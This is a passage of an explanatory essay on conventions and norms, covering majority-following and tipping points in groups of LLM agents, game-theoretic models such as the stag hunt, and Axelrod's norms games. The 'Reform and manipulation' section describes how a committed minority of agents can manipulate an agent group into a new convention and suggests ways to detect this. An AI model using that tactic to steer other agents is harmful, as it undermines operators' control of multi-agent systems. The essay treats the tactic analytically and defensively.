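To describe these differences, let *m* be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if they are evenly split. A group split 30 to 20 has *m* = 0.2. The probability that the next agent picks the first option is then approximately

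*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability, whatever the others do. In the group split 30 to 20, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time if β is 1, 65% if it is 1.5, and 82% if it is 3.75. The value 3.75 reproduces how quickly GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed.

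Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. De Marzo says in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that every model tested follows this formula. The 2025 preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities.

The formula also shows when a small lead will grow. Count a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as −1. The next choice then averages tanh(β*m*), so *m* drifts towards that value. It stops drifting when it reaches a value *m*\* for which

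*m*\* = tanh(β*m*\*)

An even split, *m*\* = 0, always solves this equation. For a positive lead *m*, tanh(β*m*) is less than β*m*, but nearly equal to it when the lead is small. If β is 1 or less, tanh(β*m*) is therefore less than *m*, and any lead shrinks towards zero. If β is above 1, tanh(β*m*) is greater than *m* while the lead is small, so the lead grows. Because tanh never reaches 1, the growth stops at some *m*\* between 0 and 1. The threshold for a lasting majority is therefore β = 1.

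Unanimity requires a larger β. Even if all *N* agents agree, the next one to choose will pick differently with a probability of about e^(−2β). *N* further choices will therefore include about *N*e^(−2β) departures, which is less than one only when β exceeds (ln *N*)/2. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by comparing the distance between *m*\* and 1 with the size of the group's random fluctuations. The time needed for full agreement grows only logarithmically with the group's size when β is above this threshold, but exponentially when β is below it, so a large group below the threshold is unlikely to reach full agreement in any reasonable period.

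Suppose β is 1.5 and the group has 50 agents. Solving the equation gives an *m*\* of about 0.86, which means 46 or 47 agents choose one option and three or four choose the other. Agreement is only partial because unanimity would need a β of about (ln 50)/2 = 1.96. All 50 may occasionally agree by chance, but each further choice then has a nearly 5% probability of breaking the agreement, so it lasts about 20 choices on average.

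### Critical group sizes and Dunbar's number

The threshold that β must reach for unanimity rises as the group grows. For most of the models, β itself fell as the list of other agents got longer. The critical group size is the size at which β no longer reaches the threshold.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reached at 1,000, the largest size tested |

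These are all 2024 models, and the other six in the study are from 2023 or 2024. The evidence for the largest groups is also thin, because GPT-4 Turbo's measured time to agreement at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

An inability to count does not explain why weak models failed. De Marzo and colleagues gave models similar lists of letters and asked for the most frequent one. On nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. The wording of the original prompt must therefore matter, and further tests confirmed this for some models. With two of five alternative prompts, Llama 3 70B's choices no longer fitted the formula well, so its critical size of 30 depends on the prompt as well as the model.

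De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many people can form a stable group without formal rules. Dunbar based it on the relation between brain size and group size in primates. De Marzo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models, whose critical size grew roughly exponentially with their score on a broad multiple-choice exam. They put the human limit at about 200 and conclude that the best models exceed it. A University of Konstanz press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives the human limit as 150 to 200 and reports that AI has a Dunbar number too.

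The comparison does not hold up well, because Dunbar's number concerns how many personal relationships people can maintain, while the critical size concerns how reliably an agent picks the more common letter from a long list. A short program that counts the letters and returns the most common one would have an infinite β, and so no critical size, despite having no social ability. De Marzo and colleagues did not give people the task, and people who could see a running tally of everyone's vote might also agree in groups of thousands. As Öz points out, human groups coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, none of which these agents had.

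De Marzo calls following the majority an ingredient of coordination, but warns against taking it as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*).

Larger groups became more predictable in Flint and colleagues' study and less able to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent in the naming game read the record of roughly five meetings however large its group was, whereas De Marzo's agents had to read a list that grew with the group. The studies also measured different things. Flint and colleagues asked which of two words wins when agents may prefer one of them, while De Marzo and colleagues removed any such preference to find out whether the group agrees at all.

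### When the options are not neutral

A follow-up preprint put preferences back in. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", but a few were as harmless as "cats" and "dogs". The formula gains one term:

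*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The bias *h* is positive if the model prefers the first opinion and negative if it prefers the second. For example, an agent with *h* = 0.25 is equally likely to choose either opinion when the second one leads by 25 percentage points.

A group can then get stuck on the opinion its members like less. For example, when β is 2 and *h* is 0.25, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 73% of the time. But if 90% of a large group supports the second opinion, *m* is −0.8, and tanh[2(−0.8 + 0.25)] is also −0.8. The majority's influence offsets the agents' preference, so on average support for the second opinion stays at 90%.

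This happens only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. De Marzo and colleagues derive the largest bias that a group can remain stuck against:

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.14 when β is 1.5, 0.27 when it is 2, and 0.43 when it is 3, so agents that follow the majority more strongly can get stuck against stronger preferences. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured opinion, using 20 random pairs for each model. It correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they returned.

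In groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, the starting majority affected the outcome on gender but not on energy. From an even split, the groups always moved towards "gender self-identification" rather than "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 agents started on "biological sex classification", virtually every run stayed with it. On energy, the groups ended on "renewable energy" from every starting point. Groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender pair.

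According to the formula, Gemma groups could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion for more than 60% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite groups for about 60%, and GPT-5 mini groups for about 30%. These percentages don't measure how often groups end up on that opinion, because a group has to reach it before it can get stuck there. De Marzo and colleagues ran Gemini with reasoning switched off and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, so these two models might follow the majority less or more when they reason at length.

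Results from newer models cast doubt on the critical sizes found earlier. In Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. If that holds more widely, larger groups of current models will still be able to reach agreement where the 2024 models failed, but will be somewhat easier to trap on an opinion they disfavour.

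De Marzo and colleagues measure "misalignment" against the opinion that a group reaches from an even split. They also write that a group stuck on the other opinion would depart from human values, but their data don't establish this. People disagree about many of the pairs, and choosing between "pizza" and "pasta" doesn't involve anyone's values. The agents also only picked a label from a list, without reasons or consequences. The experiment does show that a large majority can override the opinion a model favours on its own, which would matter if the opinion concerned something harmful.

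Such a majority can have a lasting effect even if it is temporary. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a Gemma group of 50, and later removed them. The original 50 kept the new opinion, although they had no memory of the agents that had left. In the same test on energy, however, the group returned to "renewable energy" after 225 such agents were removed.

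## Why conventions last and how a minority overturns them

A group may keep a convention even when every member would be better off under another. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters decide separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each, so a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. One hunter can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

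| Own payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

"Both stag" and "both hare" are equilibria. If *p* is the probability that the partner hunts stag, stag is worth 4*p* and hare is worth 3, so stag is better only when *p* is above 3/4. In a group that has always hunted hare, nobody has reason to be that confident, and anyone who hunts stag alone gets 0 instead of 3. So the hunters may keep hunting hare even if they all know they would get more by hunting stag together. Software agents face the same problem when a new file format would save work if both sides used it, but the old one works with everybody.

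The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) describes how John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten classified the two outcomes. "Both stag" is the efficient equilibrium because it gives both hunters their highest payoff. "Both hare" is the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game with two options, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 3. The losses from switching alone give the same answer, since a hunter loses 3 by leaving "both hare" and only 1 by leaving "both stag".

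### How mistakes move a group

Risk dominance compares two equilibria, but it doesn't explain how a group would get from one to the other. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, supplied a mechanism that needs no common knowledge and little rationality. A simple version for the stag hunt repeats these steps:

1. Two players, drawn at random from a large population, meet for one hunt.
2. Each looks at a random sample of recent hunts, say ten of them, and counts how often the other side hunted stag.
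3. Each usually makes the choice that would pay best against that sample.
4. Occasionally a player makes a mistake or experiments, and does something else.
5. The two choices enter the record, and the oldest ones drop out.

Without the mistakes in the fourth step, a convention that filled the record would last for ever, because every sample would favour it. With mistakes, no convention is permanent, but some are much harder to leave than others. A player switches from hare to stag only if at least eight of the ten sampled choices were stag, because seven would make stag worth 2.8, less than the hare's 3. Switching from stag to hare takes only three hares in the sample. Once mistakes have put enough unusual choices in the record, the switch needs no more mistakes, because players who happen to sample those choices respond to them, and their responses fill the record.

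If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chance of leaving hare is roughly proportional to ε⁸ and the chance of leaving stag to ε³. At ε = 0.01, the group is about ten billion times more likely to leave stag than to leave hare. It therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, and that share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.

Young calls such an outcome stochastically stable. The usual formal definition, also used in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), is based on μ(*x*), the long-run share of time that the process spends in state *x*. The state is stochastically stable if μ(*x*) stays above zero as the noise shrinks towards zero. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, "all hare" is stochastically stable in a coordination game with two options exactly when hare is risk dominant.

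*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) reached a similar result without Young's sampling of the past. In its model, the strategy that is currently doing better spreads through a finite population, while random mutations keep occurring. If 100 hunters can all meet one another, about 75 of them must change at nearly the same time to move the group from hare to stag, but only about 25 to move it from stag to hare. Risk dominance therefore matters under more than one account of how players learn.

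Switches between conventions may take too long to matter in practice. In the example with ten sampled hunts and ε = 0.01, a switch takes on the order of a million rounds from stag and 10¹⁶ from hare, if we ignore the many ways in which the mistakes could fall. A group that happened to start with stag could keep it for longer than anyone would watch. *Evolutionary games on graphs* accepts that these waiting times limit the practical relevance of stochastic stability. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what large populations do when anyone can meet anyone.

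Ellison also found that small neighbourhoods can speed up a change of convention. Suppose stag hunters stand in a ring and each plays only with the two next to it. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each has a hare hunter on one side and a stag hunter on the other, so stag is worth 2 on average and both stay with hare. The hunters next to them are now in the same position and switch too, so hare spreads round the ring, however large it is. Two adjacent stag hunters in a ring of hare hunters would go back to hare.

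A second objection matters more for LLM agents. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that any stable state of the mistake-free process can become the long-run outcome if mistakes are suitably more likely in some states than others. Language models' mistakes are unlikely to be uniform. After two failed meetings, the Llama-3.1 agents described earlier went back to M much more readily than to Q. Predicting where a group of such agents will end up therefore requires measuring their deviations as well as knowing the payoffs.

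### Focal points

When two options are equally rewarding and equally risky, neither is risk-dominant, but people may still favor one because it stands out. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Each party picks it because it expects the other to find it equally obvious. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon, though the only advantage of either was that other people would think of it too.

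The language models seem to treat the letter A as a focal point, but they may just pick it out of habit. One could check by asking the same model for a letter when nothing depends on matching. If it picks A just as often, the need to coordinate doesn't explain the preference.

An announcement can make an option focal even in a group with a long history of doing something else. In the stag hunt above, a promise to hunt stag should also be believable, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does and gains nothing by luring the partner into hunting stag. Small changes to the payoffs can make such a promise less believable. In a version that Bokrantz uses in an essay on Young's model, a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag but 2 if both hunt hare. A hunter who intends to hunt hare then gains if the partner hunts stag, so a promise to hunt stag is weaker evidence that the hunter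 will keep it.

### A committed minority among people

Random mistakes may take a very long time to overturn a convention, but people who want change can all break it together and keep doing so. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many such people are needed. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices.

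Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates all began entering a different one and never stopped. The other players could not tell who the confederates were. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31%, at least 72% of the other players switched, though one of these groups differed by only one confederate from a group that kept the old name.

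The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that makes a whole group switch. To explain why it was near a quarter, Centola and colleagues used Young's best-reply rule, in which each simulated player remembers the last 12 names it heard and picks the most frequent. The rule correctly predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. Under this rule, a player switches after hearing the new name more than six times in 12. When a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, players hear it three times on average, but about one in 70 hears it often enough to switch by chance. Those players start using the name, which makes it more common, and then more players switch.

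Whether this process dies out or runs away depends on the size of the minority. Let *c* be the committed fraction, *x* the fraction of all choices that are the new name, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the new name wins in a memory of 12 (with a coin toss for ties). On average, *x* then moves to

*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*x*)

With *c* = 0.20, *x* stops rising at about 0.21, but with *c* = 0.25 it reaches 1. The change comes at *c* = 0.242, the same threshold that Centola and colleagues found in simulations of 1,000 or more players.

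*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) shows that the 25% threshold is not universal. A memory of four lowers it to a little over 10%, and a memory of 100 raises it to about 40%. An earlier model also put the threshold near 10%, but its agents chose at random among the names they had heard. The threshold thus depends on what people remember and how they respond to it. It may also be predictable. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, James Andreoni and colleagues tested a threshold model in a large laboratory experiment where preferences changed gradually. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) credits them with showing that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point.

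### A committed minority among LLM agents

Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their naming-game groups, with only Q and M as names. Every agent began with a memory full of meetings in which one letter had succeeded. Some agents then always played the other letter. M was the strong letter, the one groups tend to settle on, for all four models.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) |
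|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents than this, the group ended up in a mixed state in which only the committed agents reliably used the new letter. Llama-3.1 needed no committed agents because its groups drifted from the weaker letter to the stronger one, as described earlier. The highest number, 16 of 24, is a majority.

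Ashery and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two columns to the strength of the convention being challenged. The strong convention has a wider and deeper basin of attraction. Agents that agree on the strong letter soon have memories that rarely lead them to try anything else, and they tend to return to it after a disturbance. Agents that agree on the weak letter deviate more often, which makes it easier for committed agents to overturn their convention.

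Strength explains the differences between the rows less well. All 40 Llama-3 groups and all 40 Llama-3.1 groups chose M when they started from nothing, yet overturning M took a minority of 13% in one case and 42% in the other. Llama-2 groups kept even their weak letter until nearly half the agents opposed it. Models probably also differ in how much contrary experience it takes to change an agent's choice.

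Differences in set-up may also explain part of the range from 2% to 67%. The Llama-3 agents remembered three meetings and the others five, and in Centola and colleagues' model a shorter memory lowers the threshold. The Llama-3 figures also come from three runs per condition instead of ten. For the other models, a switch had to happen within 30 population rounds. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, committed groups only slightly above the threshold often needed more than 45 rounds, so a smaller minority of Llama-2 agents might have won with more time.

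### Follow-ups in 2026

Two later studies measured critical mass with tables of model responses in place of live agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, groups of 10,000 simulated agents chose between the same eleven pairs of socially loaded words that Flint and colleagues had used in their work on group size. When anyone could meet anyone, the strong word took more committed agents to overturn in 34 of 44 cases, with four ties. The median thresholds again varied by model:

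| Model | Against the strong word | Against the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |

The threshold also depended on where the committed agents sat in a network. On networks where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median threshold was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. A well-connected agent takes part in more meetings, so more partners record its choice. For most models, the threshold with random placement was also lower on a network than in a group where everyone could meet. The main exception was Llama, whose strong words were harder to overturn on networks.

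In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight emotion words and measured what share of the agents it took to move a group from each word to each of the others. With a distilled DeepSeek model, 3% could move a group from "sadness" to "joy", but moving it back took more than 63%. Moving a group from "joy" to "anger" took only 21%, so the strength of a convention depends on the alternative.

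This also means that a group may resist a direct switch to a new convention but still reach it through a third one. However, fewer than 10% of the possible routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct route, and Flint and colleagues found that a badly timed attempt could leave the group stuck on the intermediate word. *Coalitional stochastic stability* mentions a similar effect when random mistakes drive the change, where switches take less time if the group can move between states that lie close together.

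The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and the agents chose from a few fixed words. The strong-and-weak asymmetry has held up across more models, but no comparable measurement exists yet for the frontier models of 2026.

### Reform and manipulation

A committed minority can more easily establish a better convention if it is also the safer one. In Centola and colleagues' model, players get nothing from a mismatch, whichever name they used. If matching on the new name has twice the payoff of matching on the old one, a committed minority of under 10% is enough to change the convention. The stag hunt is much less favourable because the better option, hunting stag, is riskier. With stag hunt payoffs for the same simulated players, the averaging formula gives a threshold of about 53% for moving a large group from hare to stag, but only about 4% for moving it from stag to hare.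 A minority that simply keeps hunting stag will therefore usually fail, even if it is right about the benefits.

It may be easier to reduce the risk. If a lone stag hunter got 2 instead of 0, stag would be worth choosing when *p* is above 1/2 instead of 3/4. With the file formats, every program could read both for a while, so that an early adopter loses little. An operator who controls all the agents can also change all their instructions at once, which human reformers can rarely do.

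Manipulation works through the same process. Committed agents can manipulate a group by repeating an ordinary choice, without breaking into other agents or sending them harmful instructions. They don't have to be malicious, since an outdated program that can write only CSV behaves the same way. Checking messages one by one would therefore miss the problem. Looking for agents that keep making the same choice after repeated failures would be more useful, as would limiting how many agents one party can add or how many others each agent can contact.

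Starting a group on its strong convention gives some protection, but that strength comes from the model's own tendencies and may be lost if the model changes. After an upgrade, the agents could keep following the same convention with no visible sign that far fewer opponents could now overturn it.

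## Norms that hold because violations are punished

In the cleaning game, an agent's payoff is 1 higher if it sends its file uncleaned, whatever its partner does. Sanctions can remove that advantage. Suppose any agent that notices an uncleaned file can fine the sender 5. If someone fines the sender with probability *q*, the sender loses 5*q* on average, so skipping the cleaning leaves it worse off when *q* is above 1/5.

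But someone has to impose the fine, and doing so usually has a downside, such as lost time or the risk of a quarrel. Suppose this is equivalent to losing 1 point. Suppose also that, in a group of 100 agents that meet in random pairs, one fine makes an offender clean its next ten files. Those files bring 30 points to the agents that receive them, but the agent that imposed the fine can expect only 1/99 of this, about 0.3 points. Each agent therefore does better by cleaning its own files and leaving the fines to others. If they all do this, *q* falls to zero and the norm loses its support.

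Punishing is itself a social dilemma, because punishers provide a public good that cooperators who don't punish can exploit (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). This is known as the second-order problem. An agent may still gain privately by punishing, for instance if it keeps meeting the same offender. According to Henrich and Boyd, such benefits can get punishment started but can't make it more than modestly common. Yet Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, cite laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish non-cooperators even when they will never meet them again.

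### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. He defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those they see acting otherwise. His definition depends only on behavior, whereas under Bicchieri's a norm can exist even when nobody follows it.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe the model in detail. It has 20 agents, and in each round every agent gets one chance to defect:

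- A defector gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
- Each of the others sees the defection with probability *S*. The program draws a new *S* between 0 and 1 for every opportunity, and the agent knows it before choosing.
- An agent that sees the defection can punish it, which costs the defector 9 and the punisher 2.

Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, both between 0 and 1. It defects when its boldness is greater than *S*, and it punishes a defection it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After every four rounds, higher-scoring agents produce more copies of themselves, and the traits occasionally mutate.

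Vengeful agents lose many points when defection is common. If the 19 others defect at every opportunity, a fully vengeful agent sees about half of the defections and loses 19 points a round by punishing them, while an agent gains only 3 points from defecting. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would eventually collapse, leaving agents with high boldness and low vengefulness.

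Axelrod then added a metanorm, which is a norm about enforcing norms. Agents could also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it, which again took 9 from the target's payoff and 2 from the punisher's. The same vengefulness trait governed both kinds of punishment. The norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

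### What longer runs showed

Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt both of Axelrod's models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, cooperation almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

To see why, suppose every agent is fully vengeful. A defection is then worth 3 − 171*S* to the defector, because each of 19 others may take 9 from it. Each of the others gets −1 − 2*S*, from the harm and the expected cost of punishing. Selection depends on how an agent scores relative to the rest, so defecting pays as long as

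3 − 171*S* > −1 − 2*S*

which means *S* below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Agents will therefore defect only when hardly anyone is likely to notice.

But in such cases hardly anyone will notice a failure to punish either, since the model uses the same *S* for both. An agent that lets a defection pass saves 2 and risks losing 9 to each of 18 others, an expected loss of 162*S*, or only 0.81 when *S* is 0.005. So if boldness falls a little below the 2.4% level, forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones. As vengefulness declines, defecting becomes safer, and boldness rises until the norm is gone. Chance can also start the collapse. While nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, so it can drift downwards until there are too few punishers to respond to the next defection.

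The result also depends on details that Axelrod had to choose somewhat arbitrarily:

| Change to the metanorms game | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|
| Punishing non-punishers costs them 0.9 and the punisher 0.2 | Collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | Collapses much sooner |
| Agents reproduce by winning random pairwise contests | Almost always absent in the long run |
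| Defecting gains 10 instead of 3 | Holds in almost all runs |

Axelrod's original penalties were extreme. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 171 as punishment, but it could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider smaller penalties more realistic. They cite the remark that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it.

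The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, a greater temptation to defect makes the norm *more* secure. Agents then defect at somewhat higher values of *S*, so others more often catch those who fail to punish, and this keeps vengefulness high. If nobody defects, agents can lose their willingness to punish. However, this works only because one trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them. If agents could do one without the other, those that avoided the burden of enforcement would gain an advantage. Software agents may lack this link, because reporting a bad file and reporting an agent that ignored one can be separate instructions.

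### Cooperation or anything else

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed more generally that punishment can allow any behavior to evolve, not only cooperation, if punishers also punish those who don't punish.

Suppose a group of 20 agents has a rule that each must write its nightly log twice. Writing the second copy uses up 5 of an agent's points and helps no one. Every agent fines each rule-breaker 1 point, using up 0.2 of its own points per fine, and also fines anyone who fails to impose a fine. An agent that stops writing the second copy saves 5 points but loses 19 in fines. An agent that writes both copies but refuses to fine an offender saves 0.2 points but loses about 18. Either change would leave the agent worse off, so the group keeps wasting 100 points a night. Enforcement also uses very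 few points when almost everyone complies, because there is hardly anyone to fine.

The calculation would be the same if the rule were to clean files. It depends on the size of the fines and what an agent gives up by complying, not on whether the rule benefits the group. So a group's strict enforcement of a norm is no evidence that the norm is useful. Since punishment can stabilise many different rules, something else has to explain why groups have the ones they do, and many theorists turned to selection between groups.

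*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that this turn was premature. In another model from 1992, Boyd and Richerson had punishers target only free riders, and substantial cooperation survived. The paper also questions whether people punish non-punishers. This seems a fair objection to the model as a description of human groups, but it is weaker for software agents, whose operators could have them check one another's logs for missed reports.

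Punishers can also lose less by coordinating. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) observe that people often punish free riders together when the gains outweigh the losses, whereas earlier models had each punisher act alone. In their model, agents first signal that they are willing to punish, so a lone punisher can avoid a fight that it would lose.

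### Rules with no direct value

The duplicate log in the example is pure waste, but a pointless rule can be indirectly useful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, where one agent's compliance directly benefits another, from "silly rules", where it doesn't. The label is deliberately provocative, since silly rules can mean a great deal to those who follow them. For example, Awá men in Brazil use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. Other villagers mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

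Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members of a group judge whether it is worth staying. That depends on how many members would respond to a harmful act, but harmful acts may be rare. Members can learn more, at little risk, by seeing whether others respond when someone breaks a silly rule.

Their simulation has groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim, another is the bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some agents are punishers, who lose a small amount to signal that they punish. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Ignoring the loss from signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the agents are punishers. An agent that thinks membership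 isn't worthwhile can leave permanently.

Agents estimate the share of punishers as α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β represent the agent's prior belief, and the agent adds 1 to α for each punisher it meets and 1 to β for each non-punisher. With starting values of 30 and 20, the estimate is 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 0.59. To simulate a loss of confidence, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the starting values to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but meeting one non-punisher now lowers it to 0.4, which may lead an agent to leave a group that was worth staying in.

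Silly rules make such mistakes less likely. The simulation adds silly interactions to the important ones without replacing any. If 90% of interactions are silly, an agent makes ten observations for every one in which it could lose a point. When signalling reduced agents' scores only slightly, about 75% of these groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Each time step contains an average of one important interaction per agent. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even the survivors lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers was only 0.4, leaving was the right choice, and groups with many silly rules dissolved much faster.

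These benefits disappear if agents are already confident or if signalling reduces their payoffs substantially. When agents started with the values 30 and 20 and each signal reduced the sender's payoff by 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. If 95% of interactions are silly, a punisher loses 0.4 through signalling for every important interaction, which is worth only 0.2 on average even to the victim.

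The model assumes that punishers enforce every rule and non-punishers enforce none. If people ignored trivial violations but reliably punished serious ones, silly rules would make a group's enforcement look worse than it is. Punishers also never decide whether punishing is worthwhile, so the model doesn't explain why anyone enforces a rule.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to learn to follow norms and enforce them. The agents used reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions brought more reward. They foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only later, so the agents had difficulty learning which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo,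 because punishment by other agents gave them an earlier signal.

Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised the group's total returns further. Köster and colleagues explain that a pointless rule helps agents learn how to enforce and comply with norms in general, which then helps them enforce the useful rule. In the earlier simulation, agents already knew the rules, and pointless rules instead helped them learn about each other. In both cases, what agents learn from one rule has to carry over to others. Both studies gave the agents their rules, so neither tested how a group comes to agree on what to punish.

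### Language-model agents and metanorms

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) applied Axelrod's setting to LLM agents. Earlier experiments had mostly limited such agents to choosing between cooperation and defection, but here they could also discuss strategy in ordinary language. The experiment varied two personality traits, boldness and vengefulness. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the agents formed complex norms, including metanorms, through dialogue alone.

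This is weak evidence that LLM agents would develop metanorms on their own. Barrie and Törnberg's objection about training data seems stronger here than for the naming game, because Axelrod's paper is famous and the agents' traits come straight from it. Galan and Izquierdo's long runs also suggest that a metanorm that appears early may not last.

*Reading the Room* (2026) addresses the training-data problem by testing LLMs on 48 silly norms that are unlikely to appear in that data. Some are ordinary writing instructions turned into community rules, such as writing more than 400 words, while others involve made-up words. The models are not told the rules and have to infer them from interactions in the community. If they come to follow a rule, they probably learned it there.

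A group can also cooperate without having a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies this in a repeated public goods game, a social dilemma in which players decide how much to put into a common pot that grows and benefits everyone equally. Some earlier studies treated convergence in such games as evidence of a norm. Drawing on Bicchieri's work on eliciting expectations from people, the paper argues that researchers must also make the agents' expectations observable and isolate what shapes them.

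An agent's reasons for contributing matter especially when there are sanctions. It may contribute because training made it cooperative, because it wants to avoid a fine, or because it believes that others expect it to. Only the last reason fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. What an agent says it expects may have little to do with its choice, so changing its memory to see whether its choice changes, as in the file-format test, would be a useful check.

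### Price collusion

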